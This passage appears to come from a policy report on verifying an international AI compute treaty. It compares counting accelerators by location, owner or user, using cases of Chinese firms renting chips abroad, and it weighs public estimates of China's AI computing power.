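Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as an argument that a data center operator makes to an inspector, not a method for dividing chips among states. The operator adds up the chip-hours used in verified jobs, subtracts them from the hours its chips could have worked, and shows that too few remain for a banned run.

Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s. Over 30 days they can supply 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator can account for 700,000. At 2,800 chip-hours for every 10²² operations, the missing 20,000 could hide a run of about 7 × 10²² operations. An inspector can tell, without knowing who rented the machines, that a run of this size would have needed approval under the draft treaty but is far short of the banned size, which would take about 280,000 chip-hours.

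The calculation is less exact in practice because, to save memory, chips often recalculate intermediate results during training instead of storing them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who measures only the total cannot tell whether the extra operations come from recalculation or a hidden job.

Baker and colleagues outline ways to account for duplicated operations, meaning a calculation that a chip performs twice. One of their verification methods would have trusted computers check that declared jobs are reproducible, then compare the total with an estimate from instruments such as power meters. The inspector also needs to know how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw, and they list that as an unsolved research problem. Better power readings would not solve the separate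 problem of a chip that appears in two states' totals.

### Eight proposals side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement policies in eight proposals, counting a proposal as having a policy if it included at least one measure of that type. The eight include all the works discussed so far in this section, as well as Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), and Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

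| Proposal | Chip location registry | Reports of computing use | KYC checks by providers | Limits on cloud access by non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |
| Scher and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Aguirre | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wasil and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Harack and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
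| Baker and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Scher and Thiergart | yes | yes | no | no |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Seven of the eight proposals would record where chips are, but only two would have providers check who their customers are. Wasil and colleagues and Harack and colleagues include a location registry and none of the other three measures, so on this evidence their proposals would count a foreign-rented chip by location or not at all. Only Miotti and colleagues combine a location registry, reports of use and customer checks, all of which an inspector would need to connect a building to a foreign user. The comparison does not show whether those reports would name the customer's state. Koopmanschap and Barten classify measures by whether they bring chips under control and keep them there, but do not address which state should be responsible for each chip.

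The single "yes" in the last column needs qualifying. A ban on renting chips to companies from non-party states appears only in the draft treaty's commentary, as something governments could add. The commentary accepts that, without such a ban, non-parties could keep using chips in member states through the cloud, under the agency's monitoring. This fits poorly with Article I, which allows only parties to operate such chips, because a customer that rents a dedicated cluster and installs its own software could well be considered its operator. One member might therefore expel tenants that another considers lawful.

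### Why the user's state might not matter

Drafters have good reason to neglect users if the chips themselves are monitored. Scher and colleagues want every covered cluster in a declared facility under continuous monitoring, with inspectors, cameras and checks on what the chips are doing. If a training run of 10²⁵ operations is illegal for everybody and an inspector in Norway can stop it, it doesn't matter whether the customer is Norwegian or Chinese. The draft's limits apply to training runs and the size of unmonitored clusters, so they don't depend on national totals. Even the cap it allows on chip production applies to the total made each year.

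Four of the eight proposals set numerical thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as amounts of training computation or processing speeds. None of these thresholds caps a country's stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in fewer places helps verification mainly because of where the chips are, and that who owns or uses them matters less.

The draft treaty would probably increase remote use. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into larger monitored buildings and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this a heavy burden, since cloud customers already work that way. Counting chips by user would mean tracking all these new remote users, while counting by location would get simpler as the number of buildings fell.

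However, this reasoning depends on complete monitoring. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, only Scher and colleagues' would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. Even that draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites. In its appendix, Scher and colleagues also expect authorities to need up to two years to find all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, although Article V sets a 120-day deadline.

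### Where monitoring the building is not enough

The clearest gap arises when a company from a member state rents chips in a country that never joined the agreement. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell that country new chips, but it may already have many. If "jurisdiction" covers a state's companies abroad, the company's home state must forbid it to exceed the training limits. The inspectors who would have to approve a smaller run have no right to enter the building, and the host country has no duty to submit a register.

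Outsiders could look for the site by satellite, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites cannot identify the tenant of a site of any size. The customer state is then the only party that can demand figures from someone who has them, but the draft does not require it to declare chips that its companies use abroad. The "used abroad" column of a two-column declaration would be most useful in this case.

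A customer can also spread its work over several members. Suppose 15 sites each have 20,000 chip-hours that the operator cannot explain, as in the example above. Each site would pass its own test, but the unexplained total would be 300,000 chip-hours, enough for a banned run. An inspector could not tell from a register without users whether one customer was behind all 15. Splitting a run this way is difficult today because the sites must exchange a great deal of data. The draft would also let the agency restrict their connections. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make splitting runs easier.

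Limits per state would cause a more basic problem, because monitoring would show what the chips were doing but not whose allowance they used up. A ceiling based on location would let companies keep expanding in other countries. Scher and colleagues mention the option of discouraging withdrawal by having rival powers move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The United States and China might then declare few chips of their own while a small host declared very many, and a comparison of national totals would be useless.

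In the second stage of Scher and colleagues' illustration of how governments might reach a treaty, the United States and China exchange yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware that runs them and the locations and capacities of the data centers. If each government reports its own companies' systems, China's disclosure would include a Chinese system running in Malaysia and the chips it uses. Under the final treaty, those chips would be on Malaysia's register instead. China's reported capacity would then fall and Malaysia's would rise solely because the counting rule had changed.

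## Chinese companies renting accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan

Chinese companies already use so many accelerators in other countries that several national totals depend on the counting rule. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity now being built in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years. These rentals were legal under US law as of May 2026 because export controls covered where a chip went but not who used it remotely.

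How much the public knows about a deal depends mostly on whether someone had to disclose it. A Japanese provider listed on the Tokyo exchange has published prices, dates and contract terms. For the deals in Malaysia and Indonesia, most of the detail comes from newspaper reports that rely on unnamed sources.

### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's best-known arrangement in Malaysia is with Aolani Cloud, a provider founded in Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, ByteDance plans to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in 500 racks of 72. Aolani would own and run the chips, and the server maker Aivres would supply them. The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the arrangements, who also said that payments had begun. The Journal found in company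 registry documents that Aolani is held through a Cayman Islands structure.

The planned hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani's spokesperson told the Journal that the company was then operating about $100 million worth. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear who is paying for the expansion. If ByteDance's advance payments bought the chips, a count by owner would assign them to Aolani and miss ByteDance's role in financing them.

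Aolani's own figures are not enough to determine whether the cluster exists. In September 2026 Aolani (2026) announced 22,000 more chips for Malaysia and the Philippines, due in early 2027, which would bring its total to just over 48,000. Its earlier deployments therefore account for about 26,000 chips, fewer than the 36,000 in the reported plan. Either the newly announced chips include some of ByteDance's or the plan has changed. Aolani described its customers as AI companies, businesses, developers and institutions across Southeast Asia, which could include a ByteDance subsidiary there.

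An earlier lease between the two companies is more certain, as ByteDance has reportedly been renting H100 servers from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025. A count of ByteDance's chips in Malaysia would have to include that lease, the planned cluster and a third arrangement, with Oracle in the state of Johor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names the Oracle cluster as the biggest variable in its estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies use remotely, and had to use a range of possible sizes for it. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, and none of them would say.

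### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rents a much smaller cluster in Indonesia. According to PC Gamer's summary of another Wall Street Journal investigation, Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks for around $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat had already secured INF Tech as a customer when it bought the racks.

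Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2023, owns one third of Aivres's parent company. INF Tech is not on that list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Inspur's stake might interest export-control officers, but it doesn't affect the count because none of the three rules assigns a chip to the company that built its server.

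Reports put the number of chips in Indonesia at 2,300, but 32 racks of 72 chips hold exactly 2,304. ByteDance's subsidiary happens to have rented the same number at Glomfjord, Norway. If China declared "2,304 Blackwell chips used abroad" (Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B200), the entry would match either country's inventory. A clerk could match it to the wrong country and not notice that the other 2,304 chips were missing from the declaration.

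### Tencent, Datasection and the company in between

Press accounts of Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider usually cite $1.2 billion and 15,000 chips. Wccftech quotes the Financial Times, whose unnamed sources identified Tencent as the large customer behind more than $1.2 billion of contracts with Datasection, a Tokyo data-analytics company that now rents out AI chips. The contracts covered "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell processors. Tan describes the deal as access to 15,000 B200s.

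Datasection's notices to investors show that the headline combines two three-year orders in two countries. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes the first, worth $406 million, for a planned data center in Osaka with 5,000 B200s. The second, worth $800 million, was for a data center in Sydney and brings the total to $1.206 billion. W.Media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) gives about 10,000 chips for Sydney, which brings the total to about 15,000 chips. An analyst who relied on the headline would place all of them in Japan, though about two thirds were meant for Australia.

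The two orders also kept changing. In December 2025 the customer and Datasection switched the Sydney chips from B200s to the newer B300s. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), the price rose to $891 million, plus a setup fee of $74 million. By May 2026 W.Media was reporting that the first Japanese site was in Inzai, near Tokyo, with 5,000 B300s, and listing a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok. It is unclear whether those are the B200s that Datasection bought for Osaka. If they are, chips that Japan might have declared one year would belong in Thailand's inventory the next.

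Even the number of working chips is uncertain. W.Media reported 20,180 chips in operation on 18 May 2026 across Japan, Australia and Thailand, yet the same article reported that the Japanese and Australian sites would open in stages from July. In mid-July Datasection (2026) was still taking delivery of servers in Japan, and a month later it announced further delays at all three sites. A declaration dated 30 June could have given very different totals depending on whether it counted chips under contract, delivered or running.

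Datasection describes its customer as one of the world's largest cloud service providers but cites confidentiality for not naming it. Barron's also had a source who named Tencent. Asked about it, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. The evidence for Tencent's role comes from unnamed sources cited by two newspapers, while the prices, dates and contract lengths come from Datasection itself.

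Datasection has no direct contract with the customer, Tencent. It deals with NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company with share capital of 10 million yen, whose director owns 90 percent of it. The Glomfjord rental was easier to trace because Spring belongs to ByteDance, so its ownership leads to China, whereas NowNaw's leads to its director. A rule that assigns chips to the signatory's ultimate parent would link Spring's rental to ByteDance but would not link NowNaw's to Tencent. To find Tencent, an official would need the next contract down, which NowNaw holds.

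A further order passed through several companies. In September 2025 the customer wanted more chips sooner, and Datasection supplied them from servers owned by an overseas company it calls only "the Partner". Datasection bought the capacity through Inno Japan, a firm that NowNaw had set up, and sold it on through NowNaw. When Datasection described the arrangement, the same man was representative director of both Inno Japan and NowNaw. According to its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026), Datasection agreed in August 2026 to end its part in the deal, retroactive to 1 April, for a $35 million fee from NowNaw.

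The order was probably as large as the two in the headline. The customer paid about $33.2 million a month in early 2026. That would rent about 14,700 chips at the Osaka price, which works out at $3.09 per chip-hour, or about 28,000 at the $1.60 in Tencent's reported deal with Oracle. Revenue is therefore a poor substitute for a chip count. Datasection has not published the Partner's nationality or the number of servers.

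The customer may well still be using those servers, since the fee paid Datasection for arranging the project and for the profit it would have earned over the remaining 18 months. If Japan had asked Datasection in July 2026 what it was renting out on a given date in June, the answer would have included this order. If Japan had asked about the same date in September, Datasection would have reported a smaller total, even if every chip had kept running for the same user.

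### What each state would declare

Even if the reports are right and every planned chip is in place, the counting rules exclude the Oracle cluster because nobody has published a number for it. They also exclude the Partner's order.

| Chips | By location | By owner | By user, if the signatory counts | By user, if the end user's parent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 in Malaysia, from Aolani | Malaysia | Singapore or the Cayman Islands | signatory not reported | China |
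| 2,304 in Jakarta, from Indosat | Indonesia | Indonesia | China, if INF Tech signed for itself | China |
| 5,000 in Japan, from Datasection | Japan | Japan | Japan | China |
| 10,000 in Sydney, from Datasection | Australia | Japan | Japan | China |

The table lists 53,304 chips. If the four host states declare them by location and China declares the chips its companies use, the declarations add up to 106,608. If the hosts leave out chips used by foreigners and China declares only chips on its own territory, they add up to zero. Each government could defend its choice in either case.

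An error that leaves the total correct would be harder to find. Suppose every state agrees to count chips by user and to treat whoever signed the rental contract as the user. NowNaw signed for the Datasection chips, so Japan would declare all 15,000 and China none. The total would be correct, but Japan would appear to have 15,000 chips' worth of AI capability that is reportedly Tencent's. If China then switched to counting by end user while Japan kept counting by signatory, the 15,000 would be counted twice.

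The Sydney chips would be affected most if states followed different counting rules. Australia could declare them as the host, Japan as the state of both the owner and the signatory, and China as the state of the reported user. DigiCo, which runs the Sydney building, has a fourth set of records.

Under the owner rule, it is unclear which state should declare Aolani's 36,000 chips in Malaysia. The duty would fall to Singapore if the test were where the company started, but it might fall to Britain if the test were the holding structure, which leads to the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory. Unless the treaty said which test applied, Singapore and Britain could each leave the declaration to the other.

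### What governments already record

Malaysia has come closest to a rule written for AI chips. Since July 2025 its trade ministry has required a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export, transship or carry in transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. Chips that arrive and stay, as Aolani's would, need no permit, even if the tenant changes. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chips typically need no US export license to enter Malaysia, so the US government may have no license application on file for them. Malaysian officials could still subtract exports made under permit from imports to get an upper limit on the chips in the country.

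Nvidia has attributed a large share of its sales to customers billed in Singapore, but in February 2025 a Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that products physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. Counting invoices rather than deliveries would therefore make Singapore look like a major host of accelerators. The gap is legitimate, because a company can buy through its Singapore office and have the servers shipped to Johor.

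The fullest public record of the Datasection chips comes from stock-exchange disclosures to investors. These give the chip model, price, server maker and contract length, but omit the customer's name because of confidentiality clauses. Reporters revealed Aolani and Indosat's racks in Jakarta.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the enforcement arm of the US Bureau of Industry and Security began two lists in mid-2026, one of countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining banned Nvidia hardware and of using such chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. Counting by user would put both groups of chips in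 China, but counting by location would put the second group in Thailand.

None of the reports on these rentals mentions a Chinese rule that requires companies to tell Beijing which chips they use abroad. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech, published by China's National Data Administration, that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China and far below its total including foreign rentals. So the official total probably counts chips by location, and Beijing would need new reports from companies to fill in a "used abroad" column.

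### Megaspeed and the rack in Shanghai

The chips in the earlier cases were where their providers said they were, but that is in doubt for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, that Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang.

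*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the firms, Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of GB300 chips there as security for a loan. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The reported connection to Megaspeed is through the site and its founder, which is not evidence that Megaspeed ever owned the rack or sent it to China.

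The same rack could appear in two countries' inventories. Since the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China, the original sales documents presumably name another destination. A host state that compiled its inventory from such documents would declare 72 chips that it no longer had. If China compiled its inventory from visits to data centers, or from loan registers like the one that listed this rack, it would include the same 72. The chips would then be counted twice even under a purely location-based rule, with no rental involved.

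Provider records would be little help if the provider's own account was in dispute. An inspector in the supposed host country could look for the chips' serial numbers. If they were absent, the host would know its total was too high, but not where the chips had gone.

### The rush to reserve capacity in November 2026

In November 2026, a spying scandal around Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made Chinese companies worry that Washington would restrict remote use of Nvidia's chips. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported on 12 November that some had contacted data center operators abroad about reserving capacity. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do the same, and smaller AI laboratories were considering approaches to large providers in Southeast Asia. This account comes from three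 unnamed people and describes inquiries and discussions more than signed contracts.

A rush of this kind would distort user-based totals first. A company that fears a ban may approach several operators and keep whichever reservation survives. If customer states counted reservations, they could count one planned cluster two or three times before anyone had installed a chip, while the host states' inventories would show nothing. Counting only chips that a provider has installed and made available to the customer would avoid this, but the build-up would not appear in the totals until it was nearly complete.

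Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reported in October that Aolani had signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, to start operating in the second half of 2027, on top of about 80 megawatts committed in 2026. At the ratio Epoch AI estimated for the DayOne campus in Johor, 500 megawatts would support about 617,000 H100e. The letters of intent may come to nothing, and Aolani has not tied this capacity to Chinese customers. Malaysia would have no chips to declare for this capacity until 2027 at the earliest.

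By 1 December there was more evidence of existing deals. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, lists ByteDance and Tencent among the British provider's customers. According to the newspaper's sources, Tencent will get 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. ByteDance was reportedly considering more than 7,000 B200s there. With INF Tech's racks, Indonesia could host over 15,000 chips for three Chinese companies. Indonesia would declare all of these chips under a location rule, but none under a rule based on the end user's parent company.

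Tencent now reportedly rents chips through Oracle, Datasection and Nscale, which are based in the United States, Japan and Britain respectively. Each provider could report its own contracts accurately without knowing how many chips Tencent has in total, and Datasection's contract would not name Tencent.

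## Public estimates of accelerators by location, owner and user

Each of Tencent's providers knows only its own contracts, and outsiders know even less. Researchers therefore estimate totals from public evidence such as satellite images, customs records, financial reports and companies' statements about their power supply. Epoch AI has gone furthest, with separate datasets on where accelerators are located, who owns them and who uses them.

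All three depend on an estimate of the world stock, which Epoch AI derives from chip designers' revenue, average prices, analysts' reports and press coverage. Sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 come to about 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which Koopmanschap and Barten call "chips". The difference between H100e and physical chips matters most for China. Nvidia's H20, a model slowed down for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 H100e, so the roughly 1.5 million that Chinese companies bought add only about 224,000 H100e to the total.

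### Locating the chips

Epoch AI's researchers find data centers by collecting candidate sites from public sources and confirming them with building permits, company documents and satellite images, in which cooling equipment is the main sign of a data center. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the dataset covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power at 86 sites in September 2026, up from the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten cited.

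China's accelerators are harder to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large clusters and treated the Chinese entries as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

In October 2026 Epoch AI added a way to count chips by country without locating data centers. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border and leave a customs record on their way to a data center. Epoch AI uses production data to count the chips that China makes for itself. According to its *AI chips*, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips, because Chinese companies rely more on slower models. China's share would therefore be nearly twice as high under a treaty that counted chips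 instead of computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e).

These shares are less certain than they look. Richardson and colleagues used an outside estimate that put 54 percent of world capacity on US soil, 18 points lower than the US share above. Customs totals are also wrong when the exporting or importing country fails to record a shipment. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If Malaysia calculated its inventory as imports minus recorded exports, the total could include about $3.2 billion of servers that were already in China.

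### Tracing the owners

Company accounts make it easier to trace who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, has said several times that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported capital spending. It attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft.

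Turning revenue into chips needs a correction, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and d is between 5 and 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. This adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in the analysts' shares.

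Epoch AI could estimate the chip holdings of CoreWeave, the largest cloud company that specializes in AI chips, from the company's own disclosures. CoreWeave reported 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 but only its power capacity in 2025. Epoch AI converted the added megawatts into chips using the power each chip model needs, and included chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed. It estimated a total of about 852,000 H100 equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the working chips by typical rental prices and got $4.93 billion in revenue for 2025, compared with the actual $5.1 billion.

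Epoch AI used methods like these to trace 15.7 million H100e, or 78 percent of the stock, to particular companies. It assigns another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers, which it treats as one group, and 3.36 million to everyone else. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in that last group. The group presumably includes providers such as Aolani and Datasection, so the owner data are least detailed for many of the companies that rent to Chinese customers, with Oracle the main exception.

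Epoch AI assigns ownership informally. It lists Colossus 2 under xAI although outside investors own part of the site, so a sale and leaseback would probably not change its estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company and omits location. Air Street Press also omits tenants from its index to avoid counting chips twice.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the world stock at just over 5 percent, about half its share in the customs data. The Explorer's total omits smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It includes Huawei's chips but none from smaller Chinese designers. Smuggling may explain most of the difference from the customs data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Adding these to the Explorer's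 1.12 million gives about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world stock. This matches the customs share only roughly, because the customs data run into 2026.

### Estimating the users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
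|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The medians total about 6.1 million H100e, or 30 percent of the world stock. Epoch AI has published no comparable figures for users of the other 70 percent, who include every Chinese company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the dataset began with American developers because Epoch's researchers know the American industry better.

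OpenAI's fleet is the easiest to estimate because the company published its capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts to H100e requires a guess at the mix of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, while a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.5 H100e. OpenAI's capacity would come to about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and about 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time.

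The researchers made a second estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the going price of a chip-hour. This gave 1.64 million H100e, only 6 percent less than the estimate based on power. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when spending implied 506,000 H100e and power implied 384,000.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The estimate of its power capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or rented cheaper chips, among other explanations. Amazon and Google could settle the question from their billing records.

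OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their capacity, so counting by user instead of owner would move nearly 3 million H100e from the cloud companies' totals to theirs. The best public data on users are for these two companies, but counting their chips by user would hardly change the US total, because both companies and their main providers are American.

All these figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips totalling 2 million H100e, equal to a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025.

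### Counting China's chips by how it gets them

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to include the rentals that Epoch AI leaves out. In 2026 it published two estimates of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The analyst Aqib Zakaria counted chips by how companies get them, and his colleague Nick Corvino inferred the total from the work the chips do. They compared results only after both had finished.

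| Route | Median, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The row for legal purchases is the most reliable, because foreign vendors are publicly listed companies and Nvidia designed special models for China. Zakaria adds up sales of each model and converts them to H100e. For Chinese-made chips, he uses company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei, whose Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000. It is unclear whether those chips perform as well as specified.

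For smuggling, Zakaria starts with a published estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 and counts each as one H100e. His own simulation for 2025 adds 312,000. The simulation draws random values for each uncertain input many times and takes the median. Its estimate was 240,000 until news of a criminal case, over a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, raised it by 30 percent.

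Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling, 660,000, assumes that more of the chips in 2025 were the newer and faster B200s and B300s. Epoch estimated the number in two ways. Reports of chips leaving legitimate channels implied about 530,000 H100e, and reports of sales inside China implied about 700,000. Both estimates had wide ranges, but they cover the same chips, as a host's inventory and a customer's declaration would.

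The largest row, chips rented abroad, has the weakest evidence. Zakaria lists the dedicated clusters that Chinese companies reportedly use, estimates a size range for each, and adds ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia based on tender documents and other reports. He then multiplies by a factor for undiscovered rentals. That factor is a matter of judgment because these rentals leave no public record. He has heard many accounts of Chinese customers approaching small cloud companies but doesn't know how many of those companies accept.

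Without rentals, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million H100e, which is roughly what China would declare under a location rule. Adding rentals gives a user total of 2.8 million. If only the rental estimate varied, the user total could range from 2.4 million to 3.6 million, or from a third more than the location total to twice as much. The user total counts chips that Chinese companies can access, and Zakaria notes that some of the rented capacity would presumably be open to American customers too. If two customer states each declared accessible chips, they would count that capacity twice.

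Chinese companies can probably use rented chips for large-scale training, though Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in communicating with the chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A total meant to measure capability should therefore include rented chips.

### Counting China's chips by the work they do

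Corvino's estimate in ChinaTalk starts with inference. He adds up the chips that would have to run around the clock for chatbots, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and gets 237,000 H100e. Business customers are the largest category, at about 50,000. He estimates American business use from what OpenAI has published about its heaviest customers, then assumes that Chinese use is about 40 percent as large. He assigns 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the number he trusts least. Some 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000 H100e.

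Chips serving customers are not busy all the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumes that 55 percent are working at any moment:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e

He handles training separately. His anchor is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which disclosed 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model. He raises that by half because he thinks Chinese laboratories understate their use, and extends the method to other developers. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumes that a training cluster is active for four months a year and is 80 percent busy during that time, which comes to 2,336 hours per chip:

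298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 = 128,000 H100e

Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino considers the fewest chips that could do the work. The last step allows for chips in transit, in reserve or waiting between training runs. He assumes that only 20 percent of the whole fleet is doing anything at a given moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

### Does the agreement mean anything?

The match at 2.8 million depends almost entirely on the assumed 20 percent share. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would give estimates from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million H100e. That span covers nearly all of Zakaria's range, so the two estimates would have overlapped whether Zakaria had found 2 million H100e or 4 million. Lowering the assumed share from 20 to 19 percent adds about 147,000 H100e, more than Corvino's whole training cluster.

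The last step also seems to allow for idle time twice. If 20 percent is the share of all chips working at a given moment, Corvino should divide the number of working chips by it. That number is 271,000 H100e, made up of 237,000 for inference and a year-round average of about 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing it by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half his published figure.

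It is hard to believe that the 20 percent is the share of chips in service, busy or not. That reading would make 558,000 the right number to divide, but it would also mean that four out of five chips were in transit, in storage or otherwise out of use while the same companies were paying to rent a million H100e abroad.

Corvino extends the same calculation to the end of 2026. If Chinese use of AI models grows fivefold, as global use has each year, the fleet would have to reach about 11 million H100e. The 20 percent is unlikely to stay fixed, though, because companies would more likely keep their existing chips busier.

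It is also doubtful that both totals describe the same set of chips. Corvino's workloads could run anywhere, so the 558,000 should include rented chips. But he describes the final figure as the share of every chip that China "has ever purchased", which would exclude them. If his total covers only purchases, it should be compared with Zakaria's 1.8 million, and the two are a million apart. If it also includes rented chips, the totals match but don't show how many of the chips are outside China.

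Both analysts acknowledge the uncertainty. Zakaria is confident only that the answer is within an order of magnitude, and the demand estimate supports that. A treaty body could not use it to determine whether Chinese companies rent 600,000 H100e abroad or 1.8 million.

### How much Chinese companies could be renting

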